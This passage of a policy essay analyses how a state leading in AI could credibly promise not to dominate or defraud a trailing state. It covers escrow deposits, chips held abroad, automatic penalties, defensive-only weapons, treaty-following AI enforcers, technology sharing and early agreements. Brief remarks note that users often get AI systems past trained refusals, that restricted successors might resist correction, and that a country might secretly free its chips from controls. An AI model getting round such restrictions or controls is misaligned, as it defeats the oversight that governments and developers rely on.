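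McMahan objects that these conditions leave out the people who would die. Normally a person must do something wrong to lose the right not to be attacked, and the targets of a preventive war may have done nothing wrong yet. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes make it more than 99 per cent likely that he will become a serial killer. It might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people, as we quarantine the carrier of a disease. But this would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation that it doesn't owe to a convicted murderer.

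McMahan allows that preventive war may sometimes be just. A state may already have committed a lesser wrong that makes a later attack more likely. Iraq might have been an example if it had kept weapons of mass destruction in breach of the 1991 ceasefire. Leaders who have begun planning an unjust attack have also given up some of their moral protection against being attacked, and McMahan thinks even a firm intention could be enough if others could reliably know of it.

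They rarely can, because a government consists of many people with conflicting aims, and outsiders are bad at predicting what it will do. A war would also mostly kill the wrong people, since the political leaders who form the plans are seldom the targets. The soldiers who die may know nothing about those plans, and some would have left the army before any attack took place. McMahan therefore thinks that preventive war could be just in principle but hardly ever is in practice. For such a war to be just, the results of not fighting would have to be disastrous when judged impartially, with the enemy's citizens counting as much as one's own.

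McMahan sees a strong case for Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor, partly on the grounds that it caused no casualties, though most histories record the deaths of ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The moral point still holds, since an attack that destroys equipment is easier to defend than one that kills many people. Covert sabotage of an empty data centre would be even easier to defend, provided that it didn't start a war or shut down a hospital that relied on the same computers.

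McMahan's test would first require the leader in AI to have done something wrong. Being ahead is not a wrong, and most of the engineers are civilians doing ordinary work. A leader that secretly broke agreed limits on its military AI would be closer to McMahan's example of Iraq with illegal weapons, and so might a leader that knowingly exposed everyone to a serious risk that it would lose control of its AI. A leader that merely stopped its payments would also have wronged the follower, but if the follower still governed itself and was no poorer than before, its loss would not be the kind of disaster McMahan has in mind.

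## Ways to make the promise harder to break

A safeguard can improve a settlement for the follower in two ways. It can raise $q_{\min}$, the lowest chance of a kept promise that the follower can't rule out, by making the leader lose something if it cheats or by removing its means of cheating. It can also raise $b$, the value to the follower of a broken promise, by leaving the follower with something when the payments stop.

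### What a safeguard is worth

In the earlier example, a follower that can't rule out a chance of only 1/4 that the leader will keep its promise races, because settling has a worst-case value of 22.5 and racing one of 30. Now suppose the leader deposits assets with a third country, which will hand them to the follower if the leader cheats. If these assets would leave a betrayed follower at 15 instead of 0, the threshold against racing becomes

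$$q^*=\frac{30-15}{90-15}=\frac{1}{5},$$

down from 1/3. Settling is now worth 33.75, so the follower settles, although it trusts the leader no more than before.

The deposit also breaks the tie between settling and racing under pure maximin. The worst outcome of settling is now 15, while the worst outcome of racing is still 0, so the follower should settle however likely the leader is to cheat. The case for an attack weakens too. When a failed strike would mean subordination, striking beat settling if $q_{\min}$ was below 2/9, but with the deposit it does so only if $q_{\min}$ is below 1/15.

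A safeguard that improved the leader's conduct could have the same effect. If $b$ stayed at 0 but $q_{\min}$ rose to 0.4, settling would be worth 36. Each point added to $b$ raises the worst-case value of settling by $1-q_{\min}$ points, so a fallback helps more when the follower has less trust in the leader.

The result under pure maximin depends on the deposit being completely safe. If the leader could conceivably seize it too, the worst outcome of settling is 0 again and the tie returns. Maxmin expected utility is less sensitive to this risk. If the follower can't rule out a one in five chance of losing the deposit, $b$ falls to 12 and the threshold rises only to 0.23.

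### Sacrifices that an aggressive leader would also make

A leader that means to keep its promise might try to prove it by doing something costly. Patell and Guest sort such signals by when the leader bears the cost and whether it can avoid the cost by behaving well. The leader bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whatever it does in the meantime. If it ties its hands, it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. A reducible cost falls at the start, but the leader recovers it by keeping its word.

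In their model, the leader is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating the follower, or aggressive and gains $V_D$ from it. Only the leader knows which type it is. It chooses a cost $m$ to attach to its promise, and the follower then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which costs each side $c$. If the follower doesn't start one, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

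Suppose a leader would lose 20 in a conflict and an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the conflict. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because avoiding the conflict also preserves its chance to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the follower learns nothing from seeing the leader make the sacrifice. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for the same reason.

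A cost that depends on the leader's conduct works differently. Once it has a decisive advantage, an aggressive leader will still hold back if

$$V_D\le m.$$

The follower can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds behave the same way. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive leader would refuse to bind itself at all, giving the follower a clear warning. This happens only if the leader fears leaving its rivals alone more than it fears an immediate conflict, and the penalty is at least $V_D+c$, or 120 in this example.

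The same condition helps with the type shift problem. A penalty of 100 would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later, as long as it had no more than 100 to gain.

Public pledges are an easy way for a leader to commit itself, but damage to its reputation deters it less as its power grows. Patell and Guest suggest adding other measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of a consultation law would matter a great deal. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an automated attack that was over in an afternoon. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

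### How large a deposit has to be

With an escrow, a third party holds the leader's assets and returns them only if the leader keeps its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost, so it has to be at least as large as the leader's gain from cheating, but the follower doesn't know how large that gain is.

Suppose the follower's best estimate is that domination would bring the leader 50, but it can't rule out forecasts as high as 120. Suppose also that only the deposit restrains the leader, and that the host would destroy the assets after a betrayal, so $b$ is 0.

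| Deposit | Highest chance, on the follower's forecasts, that the leader would gain more than this | $q_{\min}$ | Worst-case value of settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 per cent | 0.2 | 18 |
| 80 | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 45 |
| 120 | 0 | 1 | 90 |

A deposit of 60 would satisfy a follower that relied on its best estimate, but under maxmin expected utility it leaves settling worth less than racing. To remove the doubt completely, the deposit must match the largest gain the follower considers plausible, which is more than twice the best estimate. A smaller deposit can still make settling better than racing, because $q_{\min}$ only has to exceed 1/3.

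Ambiguity also raises the leader's worst-case expected loss, because the host might confiscate the deposit by mistake or the follower might fake a violation. If the leader can't rule out a 10 per cent chance of losing a deposit of 120 this way, its worst-case expected loss is 12, which is less than the 20 it would lose in a conflict. If it can't rule out a 20 per cent chance, that loss rises to 24, and the leader would rather risk the conflict.

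Preventing the leader from merely stopping its payments takes a large deposit, because the leader will compare the deposit with everything it still owes. If it owes 5 units a year for another 20 years, the deposit has to be worth about 100 units, ignoring interest, which nearly amounts to paying the follower in advance.

### Computing power abroad and automatic penalties

One of three problems with escrow that Patell and Guest describe is deciding when to return the assets, since a leader could wait until it had them back and attack the next day. They suggest that the leader could instead place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and leave them there indefinitely. It could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. Alternatively, the assets could stay in escrow until long after the leader reached some milestone in AI,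 which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

Another problem is that the deposit would have to keep up with the leader's growing wealth. The leader could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or hand over things that AI can't make more plentiful. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

A leader with a decisive advantage might also take the assets back by force. If the host destroyed the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the follower, the leader would have to strike both countries at once, which is harder. Destroying the chips punishes the leader but doesn't help the follower, so it can raise $q_{\min}$ without raising $b$. Handing the chips to the follower could raise both, but the follower would need time, electricity and good AI models to use them.

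Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the leader would have to keep replacing them. This is a nuisance, but the follower would get an early warning if the replacements stopped. Another country might also attack the host, as Iran attacked the data centres in the Gulf.

Automatic degradation needs no host. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, a mechanism would disable some of the leader's own important assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" clause in the United Nations resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. But Russia and China refused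 to recognise them, which shows that an automatic penalty can still depend on governments to carry it out.

A mechanical switch would avoid that problem, but a false alarm could trigger it. An override would make false alarms less dangerous, but the leader could use it to escape the penalty. The leader might also build new systems without the switch.

### Weapons and AI systems that could not take part in an attack

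The leader could make itself unable to attack, instead of relying on punishment for an attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s, is the active shield, a weapon designed to fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version would restrict where a weapon works, for example by making a missile disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Governments already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government itself.

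The follower would have to be sure that the leader couldn't remove the restrictions and wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Active shields would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal. The hardest part may be the rule for when they can fire. The leader could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and the follower could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A rule based on location is harder to cheat because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

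Aarne and Petrie suggest that secure chips could one day verify that an AI-controlled drone will refuse to take part in offensive operations. They call this one of their most speculative ideas, and note that even the meaning of "defensive" is unclear, since it might include strikes on an enemy's missile bases. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons. Still, the guarantee may not need to be perfect, because the follower would be safer even if the restrictions only made a first strike likely to fail.

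The leader could also restrict its AI systems, either by removing abilities that would help it dominate others or by training the systems to refuse requests for such help. Neither method is reliable yet, and users have often gotten AI systems to do things that developers had trained them to refuse. A system that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people later use in weapons. If the leader blocked all such research, it would lose much of the wealth it had promised to share.

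A restricted system could also help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest consider training each system to help build a successor only if that successor will have the same restrictions. They warn that this could make a dangerous AI harder to correct, and that someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. The follower would also need evidence that the leader had no secret AI systems, so the leader might have to let outsiders track most of its large-scale computing.

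All these restrictions protect the follower from subordination more than from expropriation. A leader with purely defensive weapons can still stop paying.

### AI systems as enforcers

AI systems could also enforce the settlement. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out their users' instructions unless that would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would spend some computing time working out whether the action was legal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI system can reliably make that judgement. The leader could also give the task to a different system that had not been trained to follow the treaty.

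Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers stronger arrangements. Each side could give an AI system authority to retaliate against violations even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude precedent, intended to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed the country's leaders. An AI system could respond to a small violation with a small penalty. It could also have the power to damage its own country's assets if that country broke the agreement. The other side would still have to check that the system would do this.

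The two sides could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems. A world police force has never been feasible, partly because any force strong enough to restrain a great power would be very tempting to seize. Forethought thinks AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check.

The enforcer would bring its own worst case, because it could malfunction or someone could capture it. Suppose it raised $q_{\min}$ from 0.25 to 0.8, but the follower couldn't rule out a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100. Settling would then have a worst-case value of

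$$0.9\times(0.8\times 90)-(0.1\times 100)=54.8,$$

far better than racing. If the follower couldn't rule out a chance of disaster above about 24 per cent, it would do better to race.

A less ambitious arrangement would put the enforcement in the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop working unless other countries keep renewing their licences. Each bloc of countries could then switch off much of the others' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly, but it would give countries that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Alternatively, the chips could enforce rules that no country could change alone. The main danger is that one country might secretly find a flaw, free its own chips from the rules, and then block any change that would free everyone else's.

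Controls on chips also become weaker if dangerous AI needs less computing power over time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a policy stops working. A follower that relies on chips for protection needs to know how far away that point is.

### Sharing technology instead of money

Payments tend to break down as the follower loses its ability to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows how the leader could avoid this by sharing technology.

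In the model, two states repeatedly decide whether to do AI research. Discoveries come at random, and any new one might produce transformative AI, which greatly benefits the state that gets it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. In the settlement, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to acting as they would without an agreement, which usually means racing.

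Sharing technology can work when payments can't, as the earlier example of a rapid shift in power shows. In that example, the value of racing fell from 12 to nothing within a year, so the leader had to pay all 12 at once and couldn't afford to. If sharing technology keeps the value of racing at 12, the follower loses very little by waiting. With future payoffs discounted by 5 per cent a year, the leader can keep the follower from racing by providing benefits worth only 0.6 a year, though it has to keep providing them.

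Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, as a simplified example, that winning a race is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth nothing. The shared technology is worth 30 to the follower, and sharing it reduces the leader's payoff from 100 to 90. If the follower has a better than 30 per cent chance of winning, it prefers to race. If its chance is below 10 per cent, the leader prefers to keep its technology and risk a race. They can agree only if the chance is between 10 and 30 per cent.

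The risk of accidents can remove the lower limit. If the follower's own research would expose the leader to losses of more than 10 from accidents, the leader would gain by sharing, no matter how far behind the follower was.

The agreement doesn't require perfect monitoring, because a follower that researches in secret has to pay for the work and may cause an accident that reveals it, while an honest one receives technology for free. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on fixed dates instead. But a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing to share on one of those dates, and the follower may mistake this for cheating.

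In the model, the leader doesn't share its final discovery, and the game ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. Sharing earlier discoveries therefore keeps the leader honest until then, but can't make it share the benefits afterwards. A follower worried about a decisive strategic advantage would need another safeguard for that period.

The leader could share the AI systems themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could install its models on secure chips in the follower's country. The follower could use them privately but couldn't copy them or remove their safety restrictions, and the leader couldn't take them back. This would raise $b$, because a betrayed follower would at least keep the last model it had received.

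### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA of the paper's title, inspects their facilities and helps them use nuclear energy safely.

The United States and the Soviet Union at first concentrated on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the weapons and those without, and wanted something in return. Several of them could probably have built a bomb within about ten years. The two superpowers revised their draft from 1967 onwards, and the final treaty calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This fits the model quite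 well, because the countries that objected were close enough to a bomb to be worth persuading but far enough away to find help with nuclear energy attractive.

The bargain also left them with some leverage. A country with reactors and trained engineers is better placed to build a bomb, and any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

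Historians disagree about how much sharing civilian nuclear technology mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States never committed itself to helping the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and notes that it also helped some that didn't. Matthew Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, though signing the treaty made them less likely to do so. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Afterwards, most major suppliers would help only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Gibbons finds that this persuaded some to join. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today but only nine have them, partly because nuclear-armed allies protect some of the others.

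The five recognised nuclear powers also promised in the treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and no penalty for breaking that promise. Their arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than 50 years after the treaty took effect.

Sharing may be harder with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and power stations need much less enrichment than bombs do. But the same AI model might write business software and help design weapons, so the leader could safely share less.

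### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A leader has the least reason to bind itself once it is sure of winning, so Forethought considers whether the great powers should agree to share resources while each still thinks it might lose.

In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is only as good as having 100 units for certain, whereas an even split would give each side 5,000.

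The follower's position gets worse as the outcome becomes clearer. If one side became 95 per cent sure of winning, it would accept no less than about 6,300 units, leaving at most 3,700 for the other. If it were certain of winning, it would have no selfish reason to share anything. An early agreement also gives both sides a reason to want strong safeguards, because neither knows which side will need them.

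Forethought points out that an agreement can be worth making even if it might fail. Suppose a broken promise would leave the victim with 1 unit. A side with even odds of winning should then accept an even split if the other side is at least 54 per cent likely to honour it. If the first side can't rule out that its chance of winning is as low as 30 per cent, and it uses maxmin expected utility, it should accept even if the other side is only 32 per cent likely to honour the split.

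Forethought also sees a moral case for early agreements, since they would leave the future less dependent on one government's values. The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. An early agreement would also rely on largely untested enforcement methods.

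An agreement that covered only some resources, or expired after, say, 20 years, would reduce these risks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries more willing to sign while they didn't know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if one side is much stronger when an agreement expires, it can dictate the new terms, and both sides may race to be in that position. Forethought also suggests letting a future AI system cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them. That would protect a government that had made a serious mistake, but a leader that merely regretted its promise could also ask the system to cancel it.

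Forethought is unsure whether great powers could enforce such an agreement, but is more hopeful than not. It suggests, among other things, that the two sides grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future.

Aarne and Petrie give a related reason for a follower to negotiate early. A leader would much rather promise not to threaten other countries' independence than give up its technological lead. The follower might accept a ban on every technology now known to endanger its nuclear deterrent, but the leader could discover a new one years later. By then the follower would be too weak to demand better terms, so it may do better to use its present leverage to limit the leader's technological lead.

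The most direct way to do that is to stop both sides from racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs using more than $10^{24}$ computing operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility (16 chips cost about 500,000 dollars in total in 2025). Other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining.

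Since the leader would stop too, it would gain less power, and the follower would have less need of a promise. But both sides would give up, perhaps for decades, much of the new wealth they were supposed to share. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would lose its lead under it.

### When protection looks like preparation for a race

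Advanced chips, shared technology, and laboratories that a follower keeps open as insurance can all alarm the leader, because they would be just as useful in a secret race.

Suppose the leader can't rule out a 50 per cent chance that the follower is secretly racing, and would lose 100 if the follower overtook it. If a racing follower had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the leader's worst-case expected loss from leaving it alone would be 2.5. If a reserve of chips, meant to make betrayal less painful for the follower, raised that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss would be 10. A leader that could reliably destroy the follower's programme, but would lose 8 by doing so, would attack if the follower had the reserve and leave it alone otherwise.

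The follower should therefore prefer a fallback that would not help it race. Stocks of food and fuel, land, and shares in companies outside the leader's control could raise $b$ without making the follower a more dangerous competitor. Well-hidden submarines could protect its independence without bringing it closer to superintelligence. But if AI makes goods very cheap, some of these assets may lose much of their value, while chips would probably become more important.

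A third country could lock the chips away, let the leader inspect them, and release them to the follower only if the leader broke its promise. But the follower might be tempted to fake a betrayal to get them. The veto over each other's chips raises a similar problem, because the leader would see the follower's insurance as a permanent threat of sabotage. A leader that feared the veto might secretly build up a stock of uncontrolled chips, which the follower would reasonably see as preparation for betrayal. Patell and Guest add that once a leader can make binding promises, its rivals may use the threat of conflict to demand commitments that go well beyond respect for their independence.

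The two sides could reduce these suspicions by exchanging safeguards step by step. The leader could add to its deposit each time the follower closed a laboratory, with inspectors confirming both. Neither would have to disarm first, as each side wanted the other to do in 1946. Each step would have to be small enough that neither side could gain much by stopping just after the other had moved.
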